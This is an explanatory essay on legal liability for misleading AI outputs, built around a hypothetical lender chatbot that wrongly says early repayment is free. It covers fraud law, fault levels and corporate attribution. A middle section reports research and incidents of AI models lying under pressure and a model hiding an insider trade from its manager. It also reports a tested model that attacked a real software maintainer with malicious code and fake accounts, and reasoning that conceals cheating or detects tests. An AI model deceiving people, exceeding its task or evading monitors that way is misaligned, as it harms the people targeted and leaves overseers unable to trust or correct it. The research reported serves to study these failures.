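# Assigning liability for misleading AI outputs without settling machine intent

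## What must be proved when an AI system misleads someone?

In law, a misrepresentation is a false statement that leads another person to act on it. Someone who loses money that way can often sue for the loss, and in the worst cases the state can prosecute. Courts developed these rules for human speakers, so much of the law on deception depends on what the speaker knew or meant. Companies now use AI systems to talk to customers and investors, and some of what those systems write is wrong.

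A *misleading output* is an AI-generated statement that is likely to give its reader a false belief, whatever caused the system to generate it. The *developer* is the company that builds and trains the AI model. The *deployer* is the company that puts an AI system in front of customers, investors or the public. When a misleading output costs somebody money, a judge must decide whether a person or company is liable for the loss, which is a narrower question than whether the system "knew" anything. The answer can still depend on a state of mind that nobody involved seems to have had.

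### The lender example

In a hypothetical case, a lender runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model that another company developed and the lender then tuned to raise customer-satisfaction scores. Some customers ask whether they can repay a loan early, and the chatbot tells some of them that early repayment is free, when the fee is actually $300.

The chatbot holds 100,000 conversations in a year, and 2% of them contain the false answer. Suppose each of those conversations is with a different customer, who believes the answer, repays early and then has to pay the fee. Those 2,000 customers lose $600,000 in total.

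An engineer at the lender has seen the chatbot's answer and a contracts officer knows about the fee, but neither knows both. A product manager cancels an audit of the chatbot's accuracy despite being told that complaints about fees are rising. Nobody at the lender wrote or approved the false sentence. The chatbot's tuning may have produced it, since customers like hearing that things are free, but no one has looked into the cause.

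### The elements of a claim

In American courts, a claimant must prove every element of fraud. The California Supreme Court, in *Alliance Mortgage Co. v. Rothwell* (1995), listed five: a misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false, intent to make the other person rely on it, justifiable reliance, and resulting damage. Missouri courts list nine, according to Consumer Law and Practice's *Common-Law Fraud* (2010). They divide the same elements more finely and add materiality, meaning that the statement must matter to the decision.

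A claim fails if even one required element is missing. In a suit against the company Slang Worldwide that reached the Vermont Supreme Court, the trial court rejected the fraud claim because the plaintiff had not identified an actionable misrepresentation. It also rejected a negligent misrepresentation claim because he had shown neither a duty owed to him nor justifiable reliance.

The lender's customers can prove most of the list fairly easily. The chatbot made a false statement, and $300 matters to someone deciding whether to pay off a loan. The customers relied on the answer and lost money. The lender might reply that they had no right to rely on a chatbot when they could have read the contract. That argument could work against some customers, but the lender could also make it if a clerk had given them the answer by telephone.

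The remaining element is state of mind. In a fraud claim lawyers call it *scienter*, which usually means knowing that the statement was false or being reckless about whether it was. In a criminal case they call it *mens rea*, Latin for a guilty mind. Missouri defines the element broadly, as "knowledge of its falsity or ignorance of its truth". Including ignorance might help a claim about a machine whose answers nobody checks. But the knowledge or ignorance must be the *speaker's*, and it is not obvious who the speaker was.

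Some claims do not require scienter. The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977), an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, has separate rules for intentional, negligent and innocent misrepresentation. The same false sentence can therefore lead to different lawsuits, depending on what the claimant can show about the defendant's state of mind or care.

### Who can be the defendant

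An AI system is not currently a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, makes this point throughout its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The usual sanctions would also have no effect on an AI system. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a software agent cannot face the financial and even criminal penalties that a human agent can face for misbehaving.

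Legislatures could change this by giving AI systems legal personality, as they have done for companies and, in New Zealand, for a river. The Law Commission raises the possibility for advanced AI systems, mainly because it might fill gaps in liability. But developers might use it to shield themselves from liability, and someone would have to work out how a program could hold the money to pay a judgment. Some American legislators oppose the idea. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, several states have proposed bills that would hold companies responsible for losses from misleading customer-service bots and reject the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity.

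That leaves people and companies, and there can be many of them. The Law Commission lists the developer, the firm that supplies or prepares the data, the company that builds the model into a product, the company that offers the product to the public, and the end user. Individual employees and officers may be liable too. A user is more often the victim of a misleading output, but can become a defendant by passing it on. Lawyers in several countries have cited AI-invented cases to judges, and the Law Commission considers a lawyer responsible for such a statement however it was written.

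In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British negligence case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, responsibility fell on the maker rather than the shop. With chatbots, it may well fall on the business that deals with the customer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement of how existing English law applies to AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce concluded that a business cannot escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee. A developer that has never heard of the lender's $300 fee probably could not have foreseen the harm, so the lender is the obvious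 party to sue.

### Civil claims and prosecutions

The customers would bring a civil claim, in which they normally have to show that each element is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh described it as the default in civil litigation and gave securities fraud as one of the fields where it applies. There are exceptions, such as some free-speech cases in which the Constitution requires "clear and convincing" evidence. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard.

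A successful civil suit usually leads to an award of damages, while a criminal conviction can bring a fine or prison. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* gives that severity as the reason why criminal law mostly reserves punishment for people who acted deliberately. So the evidence about the cancelled audit might be enough for 2,000 customers to get their money back but not enough for a criminal conviction.

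### The ladder of fault

Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a survey written for the US Congress, reports that a federal commission set up in 1966 found 78 different terms for a guilty state of mind in the main federal criminal code alone. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that American scholars first produced in 1962 and many states have drawn on, has only five levels of culpability. It also separates the circumstances of an offence from its results. In a case about a false statement, the falsity is a circumstance and the listener's loss is a result.

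| Level of fault | State of mind about the falsity | State of mind about the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Is aware that the statement is false, or believes or hopes so | Wants to cause the loss |
| Knowledge | Is aware of a high probability that it is false, and does not actually believe it true | Is aware that the loss is practically certain |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false | Consciously disregards such a risk of loss |
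| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk | Should be aware of such a risk |
| Strict liability | None needed | None needed |

A person is reckless if they saw the risk and went ahead, and negligent if they failed to see it. The risk can be fairly small. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a motorist who speeds through a crowded area, which may be reckless even though the chance of hitting anyone is far below 50%. Civil law is less demanding about both recklessness and negligence. Some civil rules treat an extreme departure from ordinary care as recklessness. Ordinary civil negligence requires only a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, whereas the Code requires a "gross deviation" from that standard.

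Strict liability is unusual in criminal law. Foster explains that when a criminal statute does not mention a state of mind, American courts ordinarily presume that it requires one, except for "public welfare" offences that regulate risky goods and activities. Strict liability is also rare in English private law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) mentions product liability as the limited exception, and that regime mostly excludes pure software.

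A chatbot's scale can make it hard to tell recklessness from knowledge. Suppose the audit had gone ahead, the product manager had learned that 2% of conversations contained the false answer, and she had left the chatbot running. In any single conversation, the chance of a false answer is one in fifty, and carrying on looks like recklessness. But if the errors are independent, the chance that a year's 100,000 conversations contain no false answer is 0.98 to the power of 100,000, or about 1 in 10<sup>877</sup>. It is practically certain that customers will lose money, and awareness of a practically certain loss is knowledge, although she would not know *which* customers would lose it. The customers' lawyer would argue from the whole year and the lender's lawyer from the single conversation, and whether the judge found knowledge or recklessness could depend on which approach the judge accepted.

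### A statement without an author

Nobody in the actual example learned the error rate, which makes it closer to the case that worries the Law Commission. Its paper describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. False statements about the company's products bring in more agreements, so the system learns to make them. No employee reads the messages before they go out. Section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to induce someone to enter certain agreements.

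Knowledge is hard to prove against that company, because it knew the system was making statements but did not know about any particular one. Recklessness is not much easier to prove, because the prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. After careful testing, the risk may have looked remote. If the prosecutor can prove neither, there is no offence, even though the investors were deceived. The Law Commission does not assume this outcome is wrong, since plenty of harm caused by humans also goes unpunished.

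Attempts to assign blame usually fail because evidence is missing. Just Security's contributors point out that with generative AI, every fact may be known and there may still be no blameworthy person in the traditional sense. In the lender example, the engineer and the contracts officer together knew enough to see that the answer was false, but neither knew enough alone. Whether a court may combine their knowledge depends on the rules of attribution, which determine whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Looking for the missing intent in the chatbot does not help the customers much, because even good evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive on purpose would not make this chatbot a defendant.

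Whether the customers win depends on the level of fault they have to prove. If they have to prove purpose, they almost certainly lose, because the lender wanted satisfied customers and nobody there wanted them to believe something false. They would probably fail to prove knowledge too, unless a court is willing to combine what the engineer and the officer knew.

Proving recklessness requires showing what the product manager was thinking. Rising complaints about fees might mean that customers had been told there was no fee, or only that they disliked fees. She consciously disregarded a risk if she suspected that customers had been misinformed and cancelled the audit anyway, but not if she took the complaints for ordinary grumbling and was trying to save money. If she cancelled it to avoid finding out, the doctrine of willful blindness may treat her as if she knew. Deceit, the English claim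 for deliberate or reckless lies, also requires evidence of someone's state of mind. The Taskforce's test, as given in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is whether the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about it.

Negligence is a much better claim for the customers because they would not have to prove what the manager was thinking. Freshfields' lawyers note that carelessness with AI often occurs in its design, testing or deployment. The lender skipped a test that would very likely have caught the problem. At an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 conversations has a 98% chance of containing at least one false answer. Anyone who checked the sample against the loan contract would have noticed it. The customers would still have to show that the lender owed them a duty of care, but a company that invites borrowers to ask about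 their loans would struggle to deny that duty.

Under strict liability even the audit stops mattering. The answer was false, the customers relied on it, and the lender owes them $600,000.

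## Do AI systems intend to deceive, and could a court tell?

Nobody at the lender has looked into why its chatbot tells some customers that early repayment is free. At least three explanations are possible, and not all of them look like deception.

The chatbot may simply have made an error. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a plausible next piece of text, and when it lacks a fact it often produces something that only sounds right, which engineers call *hallucination*. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known legal example, lawyers filed a brief that cited six judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a text generator "without any internal concept of legal truth". The paper also argues that such inventions are foreseeable. In its simulation of the *Mata* brief, the output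 switches from sound legal analysis to a made-up case at a step that can be calculated. The simulation is far simpler than a real model, so it cannot predict when a commercial chatbot will go wrong. If most loan contracts in the training data of the lender's chatbot had no early repayment fee, "it's free" may have been the most likely answer.

A second possibility is a habit that training rewarded. If customers give better ratings after hearing that something is free, training on those ratings strengthens that answer whether or not it is true. Researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Instructions may not be enough to prevent such habits. In the small test described in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a model increasingly favored hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as training went on.

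The third possibility is that the false answer contradicts what the chatbot otherwise represents as true. For example, it might include the $300 when it calculates a final bill but still tell a hopeful customer that there is no fee. This is closest to what people usually call lying. It can overlap with the second explanation, since tuning for satisfaction could have produced the contradiction.

The lender's records could help separate these explanations. Suppose its staff found 20 wrong answers about fees, and all 20 understated the fee. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance of that would be about one in a million. But a training set full of fee-free loans would tilt the errors the same way, so a better test is to put the same questions to the model as it was before the lender tuned it. If 2% of its answers were already false, the tuning probably wasn't the cause.

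### Two definitions of deception

In *AI Deception*, a survey of documented examples, Park and colleagues (2024) define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They based the definition on what a system does to avoid having to settle first whether AI systems literally have beliefs and goals.

The lender's chatbot meets this definition if the tuning produced the false answer. It would then be misleading customers regularly, and the outcome pursued would be a high satisfaction score. An isolated hallucination would not count. A repeated hallucination is harder to classify, because it misleads people just as regularly but serves no such outcome.

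Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not itself believe. They define belief and intention through behavior, so their definition doesn't require consciousness. Roughly, an agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and it intends a result if getting that result was a reason for its choice.

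To test whether an agent intended a result, one can ask what it would have done if that result had been guaranteed. Suppose the lender's customers were going to believe that repayment was free whatever the chatbot wrote. If they gave good ratings because of that belief, the chatbot could quote the $300 fee without losing anything, so the false belief was a means to the rating and counts as intended. If they gave good ratings because of the cheerful wording, the chatbot would still do better by writing "free", so the false belief was a side effect.

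| Explanation of the false answer | Evidence for it | Park and colleagues | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The model gave it as often before tuning | Not deception | Not deception |
| Rewarded habit | The rate rose with tuning for satisfaction | Deception | Deception only if the chatbot did not believe the answer and the customer's false belief was a reason for giving it |
| Contradiction | The chatbot uses the $300 fee elsewhere | Deception if it is systematic and serves another outcome | Disbelief is likely, but intention still needs evidence |

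Neither definition is a legal test, and the chatbot cannot be the defendant. But a claimant who wants to show that it deceived people on purpose would need something like the second definition and a way to measure it.

### Measuring lies

In a 2023 experiment, a language model running a simulated stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. Researchers have since replaced single examples like this with large sets of tests.

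Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 scenarios that pressure a model to state a falsehood about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A scenario might ask for a press statement that the truth would undermine. The researchers record what the model asserts under pressure, and separately ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree with one another, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count an assertion that contradicts it as a lie. A model that gives the same wrong poverty rate with and without pressure is therefore counted as inaccurate rather than dishonest.

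The researchers tested 30 models. Among ten leading ones, the share of scenarios that produced a lie ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so reducing hallucinations does not by itself reduce lies.

Scores have risen a great deal since. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private scenarios, the best models now score about 96%. The score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, including evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief, which together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If they made up 30%, a model that scored 96% would have told the truth in only 66% of cases. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post about the leaderboard, criticizes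 this scoring method and warns that the test is close to its ceiling.

A stricter score counts only the cases in which the researchers could identify what the model believed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts this score at about 45% for the coding model it assesses and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. MASK results may also be a poor guide to deception elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models on MASK and in a game where one player must fool the rest. GPT-5 scored high for honesty but was about average at fooling others, and the paper draws no general conclusion from the comparison.

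For a lawyer, MASK's main limitation is that it doesn't test for intent. Ren and colleagues define lying as contradicting one's belief *with the intent* that someone accept the falsehood, but they build the intent into the scenarios and do not check for it in the model. Some scenarios ask the model to continue a draft that already contains a false claim. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests another way of detecting deception, describes a model extending a user's draft that credits George Washington Carver with inventing peanut butter. The original grading treats this as no commitment either way, while the new detector counts it as an assertion.

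In about 27% of the private scenarios, which are closer to the lender's situation, the operator's instructions give the model the true facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. There is no need to establish what the model believes, because the facts are in its instructions. If the lender had put the loan contract into its chatbot's instructions, the customers could make the same argument. Those instructions would be good evidence that the chatbot had the right information, but not of why it gave the wrong answer.

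### When a model's answers and actions disagree

An incident in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt MASK's assumption that a neutral question reveals what a model believes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The model had internet access during the test, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside its task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

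In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), with a technical report on whether the model had really believed those people were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to just before the model submitted the malicious code. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

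After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions in place. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they called the attack harmful when asked. Of the seven models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between answer and action.

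It is hard to say what Mythos 5 "believed" in those runs. By MASK's method, it believed that the maintainer was real, because it said so when asked directly. Ward and colleagues' method relies on the model's actions, which hardly changed as the evidence mounted. Perhaps the model was acting on the assumption that the maintainer was simulated, or perhaps it made no difference to the model whether he was.

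Järviniemi and colleagues suspect what they call "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of plainly bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one favored the conclusion that he was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in his project and inferred that he was himself an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. If the models' mistakes had been random, some should have suggested that he was real. The researchers think the bias came from training that favored finishing the task, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

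### What evidence could a court use?

A court looking for intent might start with the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and these sometimes contain an explicit plan to cheat. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that a second model was much better at catching cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. If the lender's logs contained the line "the fee is $300 but the customer will be happier if I say it's free", the customers' lawyer would want the judge to see it.

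A record without incriminating reasoning proves much less. In their replays of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model. For every model, then, at least 43% of the attacks contained no written sign of conscious disregard of a risk. Written reasoning can also be false. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a training setup in which a model learned to cheat on its tasks while its chain of thought described solving them properly.

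Training can also remove evidence of cheating from a model's reasoning. Google measured this in a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a model introduced in October (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examined a small training run in which the scoring had put pressure on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring did not have access to the reasoning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

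The run was not part of any model Google released, and the percentages may not carry over to other systems. But the mechanism should worry a court, because a company that trains its chatbot to produce more agreeable reasoning, with no thought of a lawsuit, might end up with logs that look innocent and a chatbot that misleads customers more often.

Asking the chatbot afterwards is even less reliable. Ren and colleagues found that models often acknowledged their lies when asked, which supports the view that MASK measures something real. But a chatbot's explanation of an earlier answer is another generated answer, shaped by the same tuning. A chatbot that learned to please customers might "confess" because an upset customer seems to want an apology. Mythos 5 also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, though it had no new evidence for this. A chatbot's apparent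 admission, like the one at issue in *Starbuck v. Google*, therefore proves little unless other evidence supports it.

Experiments on the system would be more useful. *Why do models task game* tests why models exploit loopholes in their assignments. The researchers varied what they told DeepSeek v4 Pro about who was watching, how capable the grader was and whether partial success earned points. The model's rate of exploiting loopholes changed, which suggests it was responding to this information and not just following a crude rule.

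An expert witness could test the lender's chatbot in a similar way, by asking the fee question in 5,000 conversations that mention a satisfaction survey and 5,000 that say there will be none. If the survey made no difference and the usual error rate held, each set should contain about 100 false answers. A large gap would suggest that the prospect of a rating affected the answer. The absence of a gap would not rule out the influence of past ratings, because a habit learned from ratings can persist when nobody is giving any.

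Such experiments have their own problems. The lender may have updated or replaced the chatbot by the time of trial. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays for this reason. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, its reasoning described the results it was seeing as fabricated in 89% of runs. The newer Anthropic models attacked less in those scenarios than Mythos 5 did, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

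The customers may also have difficulty getting the model's reasoning. The Institute's researchers could read the full reasoning of the models they studied, but developers often hide it from ordinary users. If the lender never had it, the customers would have to seek it from the developer.

Developers hold other relevant records. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", which is close to the language of fraud, and uses MASK to measure it. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for an earlier coding model, above its own limit of 50%. xAI replied that it did not expect people to use that model as a general assistant. Such a figure can't show that any particular statement was a lie, but it is evidence of what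 the company knew about its product, which is easier to establish than whether the model knew a statement was false.

### Is there an intention to find?

Some scholars think AI systems have no intentions. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, quotes the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks of harm to people. On this view, a model under pressure to write a false press release is producing the text its instructions call for, much as an actor speaks a liar's lines. MASK can be read this way, since about half of its disinformation scenarios ask for the falsehood more or less directly. The view has more trouble explaining Mythos 5, which in a few runs carried on despite an explicit instruction to stop. Defenders of the view can reply that training had made finishing the task a very strong habit, which is still not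 an intention.

Others think goal-directed behavior is enough. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never been a description of someone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court held a man to the sale of his farm although he insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Criminal courts infer intent from circumstances, and they convict companies, which have no minds. So Gervais and Nay would ask when the law should *treat* an AI system's conduct as intentional, and would then hold the people and companies behind it responsible.

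Their argument is strongest in contract law, where courts look at outward conduct to protect people who relied on it. It is weaker for fraud and weaker still for crime, where intent helps decide how much blame someone deserves. A chatbot's pursuit of high ratings is little evidence of how much blame its owner deserves.

A third position is that nobody knows yet. Ren and colleagues leave open whether models "truly" believe anything and measure consistency instead. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards finishing its task, but call its motivations difficult to analyze. The answer may also differ between systems. A model that works for hours towards a goal and adapts to obstacles more plausibly has intentions than a chatbot that answers one question about a fee.

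This third position fits the evidence best, but it would not help the lender's customers. They have the burden of proof, so a claim based on the chatbot's own intent would probably fail. They would do better to compare the chatbot's answers before and after tuning. If the false answer became common only after tuning, a choice the lender made caused it.

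## Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

The chatbot's own intent probably cannot support the customers' claim, so they need a person whose state of mind counts as the lender's. Courts identify that person through rules of attribution, which differ a good deal between countries. Most of these rules come from cases about matters such as railway rates and washing powder, decided long before companies used software to write to customers.

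### One guilty employee is enough

Under US federal criminal law, almost any employee's knowledge can count as the company's. The rule is *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", which makes an employer liable for what employees do within the scope of their work. It began in civil law, and the Supreme Court approved its use in criminal law in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909).

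Railroads then had to charge every shipper the published rate, but traffic managers at the New York Central secretly paid back part of the freight charge on sugar. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, and the railroad's fines came to $108,000. The company objected that its board had never authorized the rebates and that the fines would fall on innocent shareholders. Justice William Day replied that corporations now carried out most business, so exempting them would leave the government with little means of controlling it.

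Congress had written the attribution rule into that statute, but lower courts later applied it to federal crimes generally. They usually require that the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. A company is not excused because the employee disobeyed its instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent joined a boycott by threatening a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business, although his managers had twice told him not to take part. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

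A rule this broad could make nearly every large employer criminally liable. In practice, prosecutors' discretion limits it. Mondaq notes that under Justice Department policy, prosecutors are supposed to consider how good the company's compliance program was.

The rule is broad, but it still requires one employee who committed the crime. The most likely federal charge against the lender would be wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud. Neither the engineer nor the contracts officer lied to anyone, and neither alone could see that the answer was false. The lender is in a better legal position because its departments did not talk to each other. If the officer had emailed the fee schedule to the engineer, and the engineer had read it and left the chatbot running, a prosecutor would at least have an employee who knew the answer was false.

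### The directing mind

English criminal courts chose a much narrower rule, the *identification doctrine*, under which only the minds of those who direct a company count as the company's mind. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, traces the doctrine to the House of Lords' 1915 decision in *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum*. Its best-known application is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), which concerned a misleading price.

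A Tesco shop had a poster offering washing powder at a shilling below the normal price. When the special packs ran out, an assistant put out ordinary ones, and the shop manager failed to notice. A customer who had seen the poster had to pay full price. The offence required no guilty state of mind, but Tesco had a defense if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The question was therefore whether the manager counted as Tesco or as "another person".

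The House of Lords held that the shop manager was someone other than the company. Lord Reid reasoned that a person who directs a company acts *as* the company, while a shop manager carries out instructions from above. Tesco's directors had set up a sensible system of supervision and had not delegated their own functions to the manager, so the company was not guilty.

This doctrine favors large companies. The person who lies to a customer may well be a director in a small firm, but in a supermarket chain may work several layers below the directors. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), the test was almost impossible to satisfy in large, complex organizations, and courts held that even chief executives might lack enough authority for their dishonesty to count as the firm's.

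Under the doctrine, nobody in the example had knowledge that counts as the lender's. The engineer, the contracts officer and the product manager all work under someone else's direction, and the directors had presumably never heard of the chatbot's answer about fees.

*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) loosened the doctrine. Two investment managers at Meridian used funds under its control to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling the board. New Zealand law required anyone with a stake of that size to disclose it as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they held it. Meridian argued that it had not known about the stake because its directors had not known.

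The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, rejected the argument. Lord Hoffmann wrote that no single person's mind is the company's for every purpose. A court has to interpret the particular law to decide whose knowledge the legislature meant to count. For a law requiring prompt disclosure of shareholdings, it was the knowledge of the person who bought the shares. Otherwise a board could escape the duty by paying as little attention as possible to its investment managers.

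That reasoning would help against the lender. If a law is meant to protect borrowers from false information about their loans, a court could decide that the relevant mind is that of the product manager, who runs the channel that supplies the information. But *Meridian* only helps a court choose among people. The investment manager in that case knew what he had bought, whereas the product manager knew only that complaints were rising.

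### The senior manager rule

The UK Parliament has since moved further from *Tesco*. HSF Kramer explains that the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company liable, from 26 December 2023, for economic crimes committed by its senior managers. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that provision with one covering every criminal offence.

A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in actually running them. Osborne Clarke's lawyers think the definition could include regional managers, heads of divisions and senior project managers. The manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, meaning that the crime involved the kind of activity they were there to carry out, as when a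 finance chief lies about the company's finances. Nobody needs to have authorized the crime itself.

In some respects the rule is stricter than the American one. The company can be guilty even if it was the victim of its manager's offence. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) points out that having reasonable procedures is not a defence, although good procedures may persuade a prosecutor not to bring the case. The rule's reach is still uncertain. By July 2026 prosecutors had not brought any cases under the 2023 version, so no court had decided what counts as a "substantial part" of a business.

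The lender's product manager might qualify, because a chatbot that holds 100,000 conversations a year could be a substantial part of how a lender deals with its customers. But the lender is guilty only if she committed an offence herself. Under the Fraud Act 2006, she would have had to make a false representation dishonestly, knowing that it was or might be untrue or misleading, and intending to make a gain or cause a loss. "Might be" is a fairly low standard for knowledge, and she could meet it if she suspected that the chatbot was misinforming people. Dishonesty and intent would be harder to prove if she was only trying to save the cost of an audit. It is also debatable whether she *made* a representation that she never saw.

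The UK has a separate offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies only to larger organizations and allows a defense of reasonable procedures. A company can be convicted without a guilty senior manager, but only if an employee, agent or other associate of the company committed a fraud.

### Adding up what employees know

All of these rules require one person to have the whole guilty state of mind. *Collective knowledge* instead means adding together facts that different employees know separately and treating the total as the company's knowledge, which is what the lender's customers need. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

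James McDonough was a regular customer at the bank's Prudential branch in Boston. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 visits between May 1983 and July 1984, McDonough handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000 but together for more, and left with the cash. The bank did not file the reports when they were due.

Failing to file was a crime only if it was willful, so the prosecution had to prove that the bank knew about its duty and meant to disregard it. The tellers knew about the withdrawals, but how much they understood of the reporting rules was in dispute. Other employees understood the rules well. The trial judge told the jurors to look at the bank as an institution and said that its knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" within the scope of their jobs. Under this instruction, the bank knew the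 whole reporting requirement if one employee knew one part of it, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest.

The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but convicted none of the individuals tried alongside it. The bank was fined $1.24 million. The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the verdict and approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide their work and therefore their knowledge, and that a company should not escape liability just because no single employee understood the whole operation.

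The lender's case looks similar. If the First Circuit's instruction applied, a court could combine what the engineer and the contracts officer knew, and the lender would count as having known the answer was false.

The bank's staff suspected more than the lender's did, however. Branch employees thought McDonough's withdrawals were strange, speculated that he was a bookmaker and suspected that he was trying to avoid the reports. The judge also gave a separate instruction on willfulness. Jurors could find it if an employee had willfully failed to file, or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference" to the bank's obligations, but not just by adding up innocent facts. *Bank of New England* is therefore strong authority for combining employees' knowledge, but much weaker authority for convicting a company in which nobody suspected anything.

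### Why intent does not add up

The usual objection to extending the doctrine is that intentions, unlike facts, cannot be combined. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania accepted that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees but held that specific intent cannot be combined in the same way.

The reason is partly logical. If one person knows that the chatbot's answer is "free" and another knows that the fee is $300, their combined knowledge implies that the answer is wrong. Logicians call this *distributed knowledge*, meaning what the members of a group could work out if they pooled their information. Intentions don't combine in this way. The engineer intended to keep the chatbot running and the contracts officer intended to draft accurate contracts, but combining those aims doesn't produce an intention to deceive borrowers.

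Adding employees' mental states together is a little strange even for knowledge. Suppose a third employee sincerely believed that the lender had abolished the fee. An individual with that belief would not be lying. But an instruction that counts everything employees *know* leaves out what they wrongly believe, so it treats the company as better informed than anyone in it. This effect grows with the company's size. A bank with 50,000 employees would "know" almost every fact about its own products, so requiring proof of knowledge would come close to imposing strict liability.

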